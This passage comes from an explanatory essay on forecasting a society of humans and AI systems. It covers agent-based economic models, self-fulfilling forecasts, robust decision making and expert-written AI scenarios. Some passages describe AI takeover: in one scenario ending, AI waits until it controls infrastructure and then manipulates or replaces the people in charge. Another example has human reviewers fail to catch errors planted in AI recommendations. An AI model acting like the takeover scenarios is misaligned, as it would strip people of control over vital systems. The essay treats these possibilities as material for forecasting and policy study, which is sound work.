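| VECM: a VAR with long-run links between the series | 0.40 | 0.77 | 2.06 |

Poledna and colleagues conclude that their model can compete with the standard ones. That is fair, but the standard is low, because a formula that uses only the previous quarter's growth did about as well as their simulation of millions of actors. The simulated actors form their own expectations with the same kind of formula, which may partly explain the similar results. At 12 quarters, the agent-based model's error is half that of the VAR, but the difference isn't statistically significant ($p = 0.50$). The test period contains only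 three non-overlapping 12-quarter periods, so even large differences are hard to establish.

No one could have made these forecasts at the time, because the researchers used revised data and Austria's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, appear four to five years late. The researchers also knew how the decade had gone, so they may have kept design choices that happened to fit it.

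The most useful result for the study of AI comes from a variation on the test in which the researchers gave the model the actual later values of exports, imports and government spending, instead of having it extrapolate them. Its 12-quarter error for GDP fell from 2.97% to about 1.26%, so more than half of the error had come from inputs that the model doesn't explain. The model also did badly in some industries that depend on outside forces. For real estate, where the official figures depend on how statisticians estimate rents, its 12-quarter error was 3.7 times that of a VAR.

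*Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) adds housing markets and more detailed data to the Austrian model and covers 38 countries. In its example for Austria from 2015 to 2018, the new model predicted consumption well, but it and the competing models all failed to predict investment. Firms acquire machines by investing, so a model that gets investment wrong would probably also get wrong how fast automation spreads.

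*Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) tests how much of the forecasting power comes from the data. Its model keeps little more than the tables, fixed production recipes, price adjustment and a process by which firms evolve. If such a bare model forecasts as well as a detailed one, the detailed model's success is weak evidence for its rules of behaviour. Policy institutions nevertheless increasingly use agent-based models, according to *BeforeIT.jl* (2025), which describes software for running the Austrian model. It lists financial risk, housing and inflation as areas where such models can support policy analysis.

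### Experiments that the model could not have read about

Language models also have a track record of prediction, though for experiments on individuals, not whole societies. Some of the 70 survey experiments that Hullman and colleagues discuss were still unpublished, so the model could not have learned their results in training. For these, predicted and measured effects correlated at about 0.90, slightly higher than for all 70.

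Predicted effects can correlate highly with real ones and still be the wrong size. If three messages change people's support for a law by 2, 4 and 6 percentage points and the model predicts 4, 8 and 12, the correlation is perfect but every prediction is double the real effect. Because the models tend to exaggerate effects, they are more useful for ranking messages than for judging whether the best one is worth its cost.

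Researchers could score all these predictions because statisticians measure GDP every quarter and experimenters agree beforehand on what to measure. There were dozens of cases, the wait was short, and a simple benchmark was available. The cases also resembled one another. Austria in 2014, for example, was much like Austria in 2013. The predictions could not affect the results, since the participants never saw them and the Austrian forecasts were calculated after the fact.

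A scenario in which machines come to dominate humans meets almost none of these conditions. It would happen once, perhaps decades from now, and has no base rate to serve as a benchmark. Researchers don't agree on what would count as domination. Governments and companies would also read the forecast and could act on it. The lack of an agreed definition is the easiest of these problems to fix, for instance by naming the decisions over which humans would have to lose influence.

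### Obstacles that more computing power won't remove

A coexistence model takes AI capabilities as an outside input, as the Austrian model took exports, and an error in that input can spoil the rest of the forecast. Small differences in the assumed growth rate compound quickly. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, assumes that the computing power of the largest training run multiplies by between 2.5 and 3.5 a year, depending on the scenario, before gradually slowing. Without the slowdown, five years at these rates would give increases of 98-fold and 525-fold. A modeller can avoid the problem by making the forecast conditional on a given level of capability, but can then predict only what would happen at that level.

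People can also react to a forecast. Say there is an 80% chance that a country will lose control of its AI-run power grid by 2035 if nobody publishes a forecast. Each 10 points of published risk frighten the government into precautions that remove 5 points of actual risk. If $p$ is the published probability, the actual one is

$$h(p) = 0.8 - 0.5\,p$$

A forecaster who publishes a risk of 80% lowers it to 40%, and then looks too pessimistic even though the warning did a lot of good. Only a forecast of 53% matches the risk that remains after people have read it.

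Other forecasts can make themselves come true. Two governments might each start an arms race only because they expect the other to. If any forecast below 50% leaves the chance of a race at 10%, and any higher forecast raises it to 90%, then 10% and 90% are both accurate once published, and the forecaster in effect chooses the outcome by choosing between them. An agent-based simulation can represent such reactions by including the forecast in what the actors observe, $o_i$, and repeating the runs until the forecast matches the result. The modeller needs a rule for how ministers and company directors respond to forecasts, but there is little data to base one on.

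Rare events cause a different difficulty. Twenty years without a disaster barely help to decide whether its annual chance is 1% or 0.1%, because the probability of seeing none in that time is 82% in the first case and 98% in the second. In a simulation, the modeller can at least repeat the 20 years. About 3,000 runs give a 95% chance of seeing an outcome that occurs on average once in 1,000 runs. But how often it occurs in the program depends on the extreme values that the modeller allowed, which are usually the least certain settings. More runs also cannot produce a mechanism that nobody programmed.

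### Choosing without an agreed probability

A government may have to decide before anyone can settle on a value for $w$. Planners call this situation deep uncertainty, and robust decision making is a method for handling it. Analysts test each proposed policy in many scenarios and look for a policy that does tolerably well in nearly all of them. They then study the scenarios in which that policy fails, amend it and try again. Epstein lists finding such "regions of robustness" as one advantage of writing a model down.

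Suppose the proposal is a legal limit on how much of the economy any one AI system may control. The entries are invented scores, from 0 to 100, for how well people fare.

| Policy | AI progress stalls | Powerful AI stays under human control | Powerful AI turns its control against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 60 | 100 | 10 |
| Limit | 55 | 80 | 50 |

A common measure of robustness is regret, the gap between a policy's score and the best score available in the same scenario. Across the three scenarios, the regrets are 0, 0 and 40 without a limit, and 5, 20 and 0 with one. The limit is more robust by this measure because its largest regret is 20 rather than 40, although it is the worse policy in two of the three scenarios.

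Probabilities still matter. If stalled progress and controllable AI are equally likely, the limit has the higher average score whenever the third scenario is more than about 24% likely. People who put that chance at 30% and at 70% can therefore agree on the limit, but someone who puts it at 1% has good reason to object.

The choice of scenarios matters just as much. In a fourth scenario, a hostile country ignores the limit and gains a decisive lead, and the scores are 50 for no limit and 0 for the limit. Adding this scenario raises the limit's largest regret to 50 and reverses the ranking. An analyst who omits it therefore determines which policy ranks first without discussing that choice. The next step would be to amend the policy, perhaps so that the limit lapses if other large countries refuse to adopt it, and test whether the new version performs acceptably in all four scenarios.

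Poledna and colleagues mention a related finding, common in economic research on policy rules, that simple rules perform well in a wide variety of models, while a rule that is optimal in one model can fail badly if that model is wrong. Nobody has the right model of a society of humans and machines, so there is the same reason to distrust a policy tuned to a single simulation.

### Futures written by experts

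Most governments that plan for advanced AI use written scenarios, not simulations. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five such scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations: a plateau, dominance by a few companies, diplomacy, an arms race and a take-off in which AI improves itself. *The future of AI*, also from the Centre, gives each scenario two endings. In one ending of the take-off, AI systems wait until they control vital infrastructure, then manipulate or replace the people in charge. In the other, people live in abundance but increasingly feel they no longer control anything.

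The team began with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. These allow 512 combinations of answers. The team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised the stories using comments from 20 outside experts.

These judgements deserve the same scrutiny as a modeller's settings. One rule applies to futures without an international agreement. It removes those in which one developer is at least a year ahead of all others but the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. The team considered this combination contradictory, but by its own definitions the combination fits a world in which a Chinese developer is far ahead, so the rule removed that world too. The team also left out futures with powerful, freely available models and no large-scale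 misuse, because misuse matters more for policy, not because those futures are unlikely.

The number of endings therefore can't be used to estimate probabilities. If three of the ten end badly for humans, that doesn't mean the chance of a bad outcome is 30%, for much the same reason that 30 bad runs out of 100 don't. The Centre for Future Generations considered giving likelihoods but decided against it, to keep attention on each possibility and the decisions that lead to it.

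Written scenarios can include events that would be hard to program, such as a disputed treaty or the blackmail of a president, but nobody can rerun one with a single assumption changed. In a simulation, a modeller can double the machines' speed and leave everything else alone. An expert who rewrites a story for faster machines may change several other things without noticing. Epstein argues that anyone who imagines how a war or an epidemic would unfold is already using a model, but one with hidden assumptions. The Centre's scenarios improve on this by listing their assumptions, but the steps from those assumptions to the ending are still a matter of judgement. The Centre's projected figures don't test the stories, because the team derived them largely from the stories.

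*AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), combines six major uncertainties into five scenarios and leaves out all policy intervention so that officials can test policies against the scenarios. This makes them more suitable for robust decision making than scenarios in which governments have already responded. Experts could supply contrasting paths for AI capability and international politics, and modellers could use a simulation to calculate how much influence people keep on each path, with and without a given law.

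### Early indicators

Forecasters could answer some of the Centre's questions with small changes. One is whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, China and the EU, have adopted a binding agreement that restricts the most advanced AI. This question needs a deadline. Another threshold, a rise of 5 percentage points in American unemployment "due to AI", would also need a rule for deciding how much of the rise AI caused.

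The Centre also projects scores on RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks on which a strong reference solution scores 1. Its take-off scenario has a score of 1.21 for the end of 2025, which was also the median prediction on the forecasting site Metaculus. To check such a prediction, somebody has to keep running the full test. In early 2025, evaluators ran newer models on only some of the tasks, so the results weren't comparable with the earlier ones.

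A simulation can estimate how much an early indicator should change a forecast of a later outcome. In the 200 runs with costly and cheap copying, for example, the simulated companies could plant errors in their AI systems' recommendations, and the indicator could be that human reviewers catch fewer than half of those errors in year three.

| | Copying is costly | Copying is cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with the indicator | 20 | 60 |
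| Of these, runs that end in domination | 12 | 54 |
| Runs without the indicator | 80 | 40 |
| Of these, runs that end in domination | 18 | 26 |

Before year three, someone who considers both assumptions equally likely puts the probability of domination at 55%. It rises to 66/80, or about 83%, if the indicator appears, and falls to 44/120, or about 37%, if it doesn't. Someone who gives cheap copying only a 10% chance starts at 35% and moves to about 68% if the indicator appears or 25% if it doesn't. The two people still disagree, but both know they should worry more if the indicator appears.

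The modeller then turns the indicator into a question about the real world, such as whether human reviewers will catch fewer than half of the planted errors in a named audit in 2028. A forecaster gives a probability $p$, and the result $o$ is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. A common penalty is the Brier score, $(p-o)^2$. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. One question isn't enough to tell skill from luck, so the modeller should derive dozens from the same simulation, covering different dates and industries, and publish the probabilities before the results are known.

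If the simulation is repeatedly less accurate than a simple extrapolation of past audits, the modeller has reason to distrust it long before the society it describes could exist. Good scores would show that it can predict how well people supervise machines over a few years, but they would not test the later step in the table, from poor supervision to domination. That step would still rest on the model's assumptions.
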